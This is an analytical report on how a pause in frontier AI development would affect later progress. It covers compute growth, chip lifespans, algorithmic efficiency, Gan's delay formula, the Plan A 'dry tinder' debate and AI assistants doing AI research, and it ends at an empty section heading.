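How developers use their chips suggests that the model leaves out too much. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the models have become more capable as it grew. But final training runs use only part of developers' compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, not final training runs, and other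 developers show the same pattern.

Developers learn from these experiments what to train and how. In a training-only pause, researchers could keep running the smaller experiments, so the simple model might be roughly right. In a research pause they could not run them, and developers would come out of the pause with chips they did not yet know how to use well.

### Making up lost research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sets out the other model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It describes a single developer whose capability rises at this speed:

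speed of progress = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

F is the capability of the developer's best model. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with that model's help, which can rise as the model improves. Research compute covers experiments and training runs. The exponent ε measures how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the speed.

The second term, (research compute)^ε, is the developer's research capacity. If compute grows exponentially at rate G, capacity grows at rate γ = ε × G. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so capacity doubles every year.

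Each capability milestone takes a fixed total of research capacity to reach. Without a pause, the total that the developer has accumulated by month s is proportional to e^(γs) − 1. If it pauses from month 0 to month δ, its total by a later month t is proportional to e^(γt) − e^(γδ). Setting the two equal gives the month t in which it reaches a milestone that was due in month s. The delay is t − s:

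delay = (1/γ) × ln[1 + e^(−γs) × (e^(γδ) − 1)]

In one example, the pause lasts 12 months and capacity doubles every year, so γ is 0.058 a month. If the developer would have used one unit of research capacity in the first 12 months, it would have used two more in the second year and four in the third.

| Milestone due (months after the pause began) | Research needed | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
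| 0 | none | month 12 | 12 months |
| 12 | 1 unit | month 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| 24 | 3 units | month 27.9 | 3.9 months |
| 36 | 7 units | month 38.0 | 2.0 months |

The developer loses one unit of research to the pause, which is all the research needed for the milestone due at 12 months but only a seventh of that needed for the milestone due at 36 months. Once the delay has shrunk to a few months, it halves about every year, the same rate at which capacity doubles.

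Gan's model differs from the growth models used to study recessions, in which a temporary cut in research leaves a permanent shortfall. Those models assume that the amount of research returns to a fixed normal level. In Gan's model, the amount of research keeps growing, so a lost year matters less over time.

After a research pause, developers in the simpler model recover six months of the delay almost at once but never recover the rest. In Gan's model, they recover more slowly at first but eventually make up nearly all of the delay, because the extra chips speed up research as well as training.

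### Why AI's help with research does not change the delay

The productivity term φ(F) does not appear in the delay formula. A paused developer does research with a worse model than it would have had, but this does not lengthen the delay, because the developer passes through the same capability levels with or without the pause and gets the same help at each level. Every milestone therefore needs the same total research capacity either way, and compute alone determines how quickly the developer can supply it.

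AI's help does widen the gap. Gan's scenario covers 18 months of progress, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering (0 on his scale) to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks (1). By the end, the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start.

Suppose the developer pauses for the first 12 months. His equations put it at 0.23 in month 18, when it would have reached 1 without the pause. If the help from AI stayed constant and reaching 1 without a pause still took 18 months, it would be at 0.45. The shortfall is much larger in the first case, but in both cases the developer is 7.6 months behind in month 18 and finishes 5.2 months late.

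AI's help can still affect the delay indirectly by bringing milestones forward. If it compressed the whole 18 months of progress into three, the last milestone would be due only three months after the pause began. It would arrive 10.6 months late, because chip growth would have had little time to make up the loss. A developer that paused just before a very rapid burst of progress would therefore face nearly the full delay throughout the burst.

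The formula also assumes that a pause does not change how productive research is at a given capability level. If the best researchers left and capacity were permanently a tenth lower, a 1.8-month delay would remain no matter how long the chip supply kept growing.

### What happens if chip growth slows too

Gan mostly assumes that compute grows at the same rate whether or not the developer pauses, though he also considers a pause in which compute doesn't grow. His equation can be extended to pauses in which the number of chips grows more slowly or some chips are lost. The table shows the delay in months after a 12-month pause under four assumptions about the number of chips during the pause. In each case, the number of chips grows at its usual rate afterwards.

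| Milestone due (months after the pause began) | Usual growth | Half the usual rate | No growth | Half the chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 12 | 15.3 |
| 24 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 12 | 16.7 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 12 | 17.4 |
| Long run | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

If the developer's stock of chips grows at half its usual rate, it is six months behind its trend when the pause ends, and the delay in capabilities settles at six months. If the stock does not grow, it is 12 months behind, and the developer repeats its original path exactly a year late. If the developer loses half its chips, perhaps because a cloud company rents them to someone else, its stock is 18 months behind, and the delay in capabilities grows towards 18 months.

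In this model, the length of the pause determines how late the first milestones are, but capabilities then approach the path set by the outside input, chips. The long-run delay in capabilities therefore equals the delay in chips. Capabilities return fully to trend only if chips are on trend, either because their growth never slowed or because manufacturers later make up the lost production. The Solow model describes one way that could happen.

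A developer can also make up lost time by shifting compute from customers to research. In Gan's scenario, half of the compute goes to capability research and most of the rest to customers. If the developer raised the research share to 90% after a 12-month pause, a milestone due at 24 months would arrive one month late, and one due at 36 months would arrive almost two months early. The developer would have to turn away most of its customers.

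Gan is more interested in a developer that chooses to stay behind schedule. After a year's pause, the developer has four times as much compute as before, so it can follow its original path exactly 12 months late with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. A government could therefore require a constant delay, even while chips were plentiful, by limiting the share of compute that developers use for capability research.

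All these numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18-month period from the AI Futures Project's judgments and chose the exponent and the growth of compute as illustrations. The formula depends on the equation behind it but not on those choices. The model also leaves out rival developers, although Gan has a companion paper on pauses agreed between countries.

### How fast AI compute is growing

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which fits the leading developers better than the world as a whole. Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. By this measure, OpenAI's compute rose from about 100,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, quadrupling each year.

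The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a similar growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. By November 2026, annual growth in computing capacity had slowed somewhat to 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Sales of new chips, measured by computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

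The leading developers' compute cannot grow faster than the world's total for long. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of that total at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. They reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

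That rate may fall further. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that annual growth in AI compute will drop from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts slower growth, because larger projects take longer to deliver. According to the same piece, developers could keep expanding training at the old pace for a year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

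Slower growth in compute would make recovery from a pause much slower. This table uses Gan's exponent of 0.5 and a 12-month pause:

| Annual growth of research compute | Delay of a milestone due at 12 months | Due at 24 months | Due at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (OpenAI, 2024 and 2025) | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 2.6 times (the world, year to November 2026) | 8.1 months | 5.3 months | 3.4 months |
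| 1.25 times (forecast for 2031) | 10.8 months | 9.7 months | 8.7 months |

If the forecast of slower compute growth is right, a pause in 2026 would therefore leave a shorter delay than an equally long pause in the 2030s. When compute grows 1.25 times a year, the delay is still almost nine months after three years, and forecasters could easily mistake it for a permanent one.

The exponent ε matters about as much. With compute quadrupling yearly, a milestone due at 36 months arrives 4.7 months late if ε is 0.25, 2.0 months late if ε is 0.5, and less than two weeks late if ε is 1, when doubling compute doubles the speed of research. Researchers have no precise estimate of ε for frontier AI research.

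*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides some independent support for tying progress to compute. It starts from the fact that METR's time horizons and the compute behind AI both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and the paper derives that time horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. The model assumes that software alone does not drive an acceleration. If AI systems can speed up AI research without many more chips, progress could be faster than compute growth implies.

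Epoch AI points out that chips would keep accumulating even if spending on them stopped growing. If sales stayed flat for a year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the world's stock would end the year only about three and a half months behind trend, because manufacturers would still be delivering large numbers of chips. But if sales then resumed their usual growth from that level, they would remain a year behind trend, and the stock's delay would gradually approach 12 months too. Forecasters therefore need to watch chip production during a pause as well as the number of chips already in data centres. This leaves open whether developers' revenue could keep paying for that production.

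### How long the chips last

Chips bought early in a long pause might be worn out or obsolete by the end. Estimates of their useful life differ widely, partly because people define it differently. The experts in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought a chip could train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more. An investment manager in Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (2026) thinks the hardware may be worthless after as little as three years. Epoch AI puts the typical life of Nvidia's chips at three to six years, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* describes six years as the emerging standard in company accounts.

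Some chips last longer. Goedecke notes in a blog post that Google has run its own AI chips at full use for eight years. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which first went on sale in 2020.

Old chips usually become uneconomic before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that the electricity supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. Each new generation does more computing per watt, so at some point the owner earns more by using an old chip's power to run a new one. Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months. If a full freeze stopped new chips from appearing, owners would lose this reason to retire old ones, and chips would stay useful for longer.

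Chip ageing matters little as long as sales keep growing. When sales grow 2.5 times a year, chips less than a year old account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and chips more than three years old for only about 6%. At the end of a two-year training-only pause, most of the available compute would come from chips bought during the pause.

The effect of a full freeze depends on its length and on how long chips last. If every chip lasted three years, owners would lose about 10% of their computing power in a one-year freeze, 36% in two years and all of it in three. If every chip lasted six years, they would lose less than 1% in one year, 2% in two and 6% in three. A 10% loss equals about six weeks of growth, and new chips would soon make it negligible once production resumed. A three-year freeze could be much more damaging if the shorter lifespan estimates were right, because developers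 might have almost no working chips left.

### Plan A and the dry tinder objection

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which research slows while chips accumulate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises it as a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, share research and jointly control the supply of chips. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040.

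Plan A is less strict than a research pause. Developers can use the growing supply of chips to build more capable systems, but only with methods that an international body considers safe enough.

Tom Davidson criticises this arrangement in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do this faster, and progress accelerates out of control. Plan A pauses software progress just before this would happen. The world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold from the start of the deal around 2030 to 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Davidson compares the accumulating chips to dry tinder around a fire.

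The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than in 2030, and a year's progress would take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

A fivefold speedup for a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an ε of about 0.7 in Gan's equation. With that value and the same growth in compute, the equation gives a similar result for a three-year research pause. After the pause, the developer would need about three and a half weeks to make the progress it would otherwise have made in the first year. This is longer than two weeks because compute would also have grown during that first year without a pause. Even at that speed, the milestone due at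 the end of that year would arrive more than two years late, because the developer had spent three years waiting.

Davidson's figures depend heavily on how quickly chips accumulate. To grow 100-fold in three years, compute has to grow almost fivefold a year, compared with 2.6-fold now. At the current rate, it would grow about 18-fold by 2033, and the explosion would be about seven times faster. At the 1.25-fold annual growth forecast for 2031, compute would only double, and the explosion would be 1.6 times faster. The 100-fold growth is conceivable, since the scenario also assumes that AI makes the economy grow explosively, which could pay for many more chips. With Gan's ε of 0.5, even 100 times more compute would make research only ten times faster.

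Algorithms could accumulate during a pause, as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and the international body then decides which are too dangerous to use. If the deal collapsed, anyone could adopt the banned algorithms at once. This part of the overhang works as in the simpler model of capability, so a developer could make up some of the lost ground in its first training run.

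It is less clear whether a faster explosion would be more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk. These results assume that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how fast. Davidson rejects that assumption for an explosion lasting days or weeks. He thinks the added speed matters most to people who expect a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, because Plan A would remove the shortage.

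Davidson raised this objection in comments on a draft of the AI Futures Project's plan. The project's main answer is that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. This would destroy the accumulated chips, so developers could not use them to catch up. Davidson doubts that a government would do this, since it would also have to destroy factories and much of the economy. The AI Futures Project also considered a complete shutdown of AI development, but thought that such an agreement would be less stable and harder to get governments to accept.

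Davidson leans towards limiting chips instead. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, developers would have no large stock of new chips to use. Under Gan's equation, capabilities would stay behind trend by about as long as the limit on chips had lasted, unless manufacturers later made up the lost production.

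Davidson acknowledges that limiting chips has a serious drawback, because developers with less compute may have to rely on smaller models that reason in internal signals people cannot read. These are harder to check than very large models, which can be capable while reasoning in readable text. He is unsure whether limiting chips is safer overall, but he would start there because governments could allow more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade anyone to destroy existing data centres.

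## How much AI knowledge depends on frontier training

Chips can accumulate during a pause even if nobody learns to use them better. If developers learn to build a better model mainly by building the one before it, a pause also stops that learning, and extra chips make up for only part of the loss. If they learn mainly from papers and small experiments, most of the learning can continue.

### A giant training run done too early

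In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if a company had trained it in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. He also asks how much better a training run of 10^28 calculations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 took, would go in a few years than now. A large difference would mean that much of a model's capability comes from what developers learn between the two dates.

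Estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how capable a model OpenAI could have trained in 2018 with the compute it used for GPT-4 in 2022. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they improved 81-fold over those four years. The 2018 model would then have matched one trained in 2022 with 1/81 of GPT-4's compute, which is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, the fraction is 1/10,000. Even these estimates are too favorable to the 2018 model, because nobody then had experience keeping such a large run stable, and OpenAI might not have finished it.

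Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens when a developer resumes training. They correspond to the immediate return and the constant delay described earlier. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them, but doesn't know where.

He doubts a full return for two reasons. First, experience matters, since a training run of 10^28 calculations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year before. Second, AI progress leads to more progress. Better models speed up research, bring in revenue and investment, attract talented staff and produce useful data, such as records of how people use chatbots. Frightening capabilities could have the opposite effect by provoking restrictions, but he expects these feedback loops to help progress on balance, and a pause would suspend them.

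In Gan's model, AI's help with research leaves the delay unchanged, but a delay in chips, which revenue and investment pay for, also delays capabilities. Stein-Perlman's argument is therefore stronger for money and staff than for research help.

### What developers know

What developers know about building models falls into four parts, and a pause would affect each differently.

Published methods are available to anyone who can read the papers and code. The most important is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers described in 2017 and that almost all of today's language models use.

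Researchers can test other methods on small models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports experiments on a 165-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Together, three well-known improvements cut the compute it needed to reach the same accuracy by a factor of about 3.5. One of them, layer normalisation, keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range and helps models of every size.

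Some methods help only at large scale, or researchers notice the benefit only there. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, dates from 2019. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and saw little benefit. It later became important in large models such as Google's PaLM.

The last part is practical skill in running large projects. As models grow, memory runs out, training becomes too slow, and the signals that adjust the model can explode or vanish. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) think model research has contributed mainly by removing such obstacles, which made it possible to use more compute. Engineers can write down much of what they learn, but some of it is judgement that comes from dealing with failures.

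| Part of the knowledge | Training-only pause | Research pause or full freeze | One-developer pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Keep growing | Stay available but stop growing | Keep growing, and the paused company can use them |
| Methods testable on small models | Keep growing | Stop growing | Keep growing at rivals, and at the paused company if it continues research |
| Methods that need large scale | Untested candidates accumulate | Stop growing | Grow at rivals, who may keep them secret |
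| Skill in running large projects | Fades slowly if staff can practise on runs of existing size | Fades faster, especially if staff leave | Fades at the paused company and grows at rivals |

How much belongs in each row depends on the wording of the rules. If a training-only pause allowed runs up to the size of the current frontier, researchers could do experiments that would have counted as frontier training a few years earlier. Engineers could also stay in practice, unlike the aircraft workers whose skills faded when orders fell. A much lower limit on compute would leave more methods untested.

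### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reviews estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers have mostly used two approaches. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how quickly that amount of compute fell. The other is to fit an equation linking compute, capability and time to data on many models.

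Both approaches lack data, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Looking at a few record-setting models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a comparable model, and used about a fifth as much training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve more than 240 million times in a year. Fitted equations often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill of METR has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers as much as nine times too high.

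Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the best-known estimate, that pretraining methods became about three times as efficient each year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 after a later update. Better algorithms contributed about half as much as growing compute. The Transformer alone was equivalent to almost two years of progress.

Later estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on one scale. Its main method gives 6× per year, and two alternatives give 10× and 20×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× to 60× by tracking the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. Ho's own best guess, which includes the training stages after pretraining, is 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

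Two estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate progress at about threefold a year, the same as Epoch AI's original figure. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Epoch AI's figure concerns the cost of training a model, while the other concerns the cost of using one. It attributes most of the fall in the cost of use to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

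Distillation trains a model to copy a stronger one, so it can reproduce existing capabilities with much less compute but does not produce higher ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only about 3% of the teacher's training compute. If every developer paused, nobody would have a better model to distil. The highest estimates of how fast methods improve partly measure how quickly followers catch up, so they probably overstate the rate of improvement at the frontier.

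### Gains that grow with compute

Methods can become much more efficient without many new inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They reversed a small Transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, an older kind of network, cut it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

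Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended these trends to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data made up 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

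The study extrapolates a long way from small models. Ho objected that an earlier version extrapolated across five powers of ten of compute, and the revised version still does so across at least four. The study also did not test better training data, and its exact totals are sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at sizes nobody tested.

Patel and Han tested the effect of data as well as training recipes. They paired each year's public recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text dataset, and trained models with up to 10^19 calculations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year. This is well below three times a year, partly because the models were too small to show gains that depend on scale.

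This result is some evidence that capabilities could recover after a training-only pause, since researchers could keep filtering and comparing data on small models. But Patel and Han caution that large models may benefit less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. Some improvements that researchers found during a pause might therefore help less than expected in full-size models.

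Dependence on scale would both help and hinder recovery. It would help because developers who already have the Transformer get a bigger advantage from it whenever they train a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels, so growth in compute alone multiplied the benefit more than fourfold. After a pause, developers would get gains of this kind in their first larger run, even if nobody had done any research during the pause.

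Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute make new scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as harder to use, because a method that is excellent at large scale may look ordinary or even harmful on a small model.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express an extreme version of this dependence in an equation:

capability = min(A, T) × T

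A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until developers get more compute. A research pause would not slow capability growth at first if algorithms were already ahead of compute when it began, but if they were behind, every month without research would leave some compute underused.

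They also suggest that developers found methods suited to large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. If researchers couldn't do larger training runs, they might look for ways to get more from small ones, as academic laboratories already do. A pause could then produce a different set of improvements, some of which would also work at large scale. Stein-Perlman is sceptical, and asks why a developer would have neglected such gains before if they were within reach.

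### A one-year pause in numbers

A short formula combines chips and methods. Let h be the yearly growth of effective compute from hardware and a the growth from algorithms, both in powers of ten. Let f be the share of algorithmic work that continues during the pause. After a one-year pause, the share of a normal year's growth that developers can use at once is:

(h + f × a) / (h + a)

The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which makes h 0.415. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a is 0.477, and if they become ten times as efficient, a is 1. The table shows the share available and, in brackets, the delay that remains after the first full training run.

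| Yearly gain from algorithms | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 58% (5.0 months) | 79% (2.5 months) | 100% (none) |
| 3 times | 47% (6.4 months) | 73% (3.2 months) | 100% (none) |
| 10 times | 29% (8.5 months) | 65% (4.2 months) | 100% (none) |
| 50 times | 20% (9.6 months) | 60% (4.8 months) | 100% (none) |

The faster algorithms normally improve relative to growth in computing power, the more a research pause slows progress, because computing power then supplies a smaller share of the growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four to five times a year. If it grows 4.5 times in a year and algorithms improve threefold, 58% of that year's growth would still be available even if all algorithmic work had stopped.

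These are delays after one training run. In Gan's model the additional chips would then speed up research and shrink the remaining delay further.

The hardest number to estimate is f. It is probably above zero even in a research pause, because existing methods become more valuable as compute grows. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, this effect accounted for about a third of algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, though compute grew faster in those years than the world's computing capacity is growing now.

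In a training-only pause, f could range from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If developers learned equally from every unit of compute, f would be close to 0.9. But some of those experiments were large, and developers may learn things from a final run that they couldn't learn from any number of small ones.

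A company that restricts part of its research can quickly shift to other work. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This reallocation is weak evidence about f, since researchers may have learned less from the substitute work.

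### AI that does AI research

AI assistants would do much of the work that continued during a pause, but they would not improve. A training-only pause would probably let developers keep using them. A research pause would have to forbid both people and AI systems from doing capability research, or it would stop only part of the work.

AI's share of this research has grown very quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude had taken over. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

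In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously. Claude models supplied the ratings, so the rise is more informative than the exact level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the figures would probably change if companies coordinated to slow frontier development.

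OpenAI measured how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

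By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people decided which results to pursue.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate how much freezing these assistants for a year would reduce research productivity. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents came into use in early 2025. The figure is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that Claude had made them four times as productive. At 9% a point, researchers whose assistants were ten points behind trend would be about 42% as productive as they would have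 been with assistants on trend.

Developers could partly compensate by running more copies of the old assistants. Earlier research that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that one point of improvement is worth 16 to 35% more computing power for running models. If that power grew 2.6-fold during a year's pause, the growth would replace three to six points of missing improvement. A normal year brings at least ten points, since Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released less than 19 months before the paper appeared.

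The benefit of extra copies may also run out. In a METR study, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their early improvements cost little, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that frozen assistants would help most in the early months of a pause, while easy improvements remained, whereas better assistants might have found the harder ones.

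The need to run experiments could limit research even when labour is plentiful. OpenAI lists compute among the factors that hold research back, and expects it to matter more as AI removes other obstacles. Economists don't know how far extra labour can replace experiments. The main attempt to measure this, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They suggest that companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, although this would be expensive.

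A training-only pause would ease a shortage of compute for experiments. Chips would keep arriving, and developers could also run experiments on the ones they had intended for larger training runs. Research on small models might then go faster than usual, even with AI assistants that had stopped improving.

### Does each generation teach what the next one needs?

Developers may learn things from each frontier model that they need for the next and can't learn in any other way. For this to make every later model late by the full length of a pause, four things have to be true:

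1. The most valuable new methods work, or show that they work, only at large scale.
2. Developers can identify those methods only by training large models.
3. Each increase in size reveals new problems, so developers cannot skip the sizes in between.
4. Working through those sizes takes a fixed amount of time, however many chips developers have.

There is good evidence that methods suited to large scale have mattered most. Josephson puts their gains at 10 to 50 times or more, and suggests they may account for about 99% of the total historical gain. His estimates rest on a small model and a literature review, and most of the effect comes from the Transformer and its descendants. Developers would still have the Transformer during a pause, so the argument for a permanent delay depends on methods that nobody has yet discovered or confirmed.

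Small experiments have misled researchers. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published rules for how much data a model of a given size needs. They recommended too little data, partly because they had derived the rules from small models. Others corrected the rules in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, training a model on people's ratings of its answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for GPT-4.

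Tom Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford frontier-sized runs. Gundlach and colleagues' own study partly supports him, because they detected the Transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, though only by comparing several sizes.

Josephson answers that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers have. This is a fair objection to hopes of rapid progress with little compute, but it gives little reason to expect lasting delay after a training-only pause, because developers could continue those experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how far a developer can get this way. It used methods that work best at scale to train its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with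 about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

Reinforcement learning is the best example of one generation of models making the next possible. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) explains that the method began to work on language models partly because they had become good enough to succeed sometimes before this training began. If developers had paused just before their models reached that level, they could have studied the method for a year without finding out how well it would work on more capable models.

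Further training can also make an existing model much more capable without a new pretraining run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from later stages of training. Training those successors would have broken a strict pause, since they were more capable than the models before them. But developers could prepare such methods on smaller models during a pause, then apply them to the best existing model as soon as it ended, without waiting for a new pretraining run.

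The remaining delay is the time it takes to work through the missing sizes. Suppose a developer normally releases a new generation every six months, after three months of training and three months of preparation and analysis. It would miss two generations during a one-year pause. If it then has 2.6 times as many chips and can use them all efficiently, each missing training run takes about five weeks instead of 13. Preparation and analysis still take three months per generation, so the two generations take a little over eight months instead of 12, and the second arrives about eight months late. The delay would be shorter if developers could skip one generation or analyse it faster.

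Gan's model differs most from the case for lasting delay in assuming that developers can make up any amount of missed research with enough compute. If each lesson depends on the one before, extra chips shorten the training runs but not the thinking between them. Adding researchers may not help much either. A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page argues that even millions of AI researchers could be limited in how well they divide up work and recombine the results.

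The length of the pause therefore matters. In a pause of a few months, developers miss at most one generation of models and have a fairly short list of untested ideas to try afterwards. Over several years, the list grows, but so does the chance that the early ideas on it are wrong. Later ideas that build on them would then fail too, and developers would find out only when they resumed large training runs.

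## Expectations, investment and how a pause ends

Chips accumulate during a pause only if someone keeps buying them. Revenue from existing models funds some of these purchases, and AI companies and their backers fund the rest in the hope that better models will earn more. During a pause, companies could keep selling existing models, but better ones would be delayed. How much they kept spending on chips would depend on when and how investors expected the pause to end.

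### When progress pays for its own inputs

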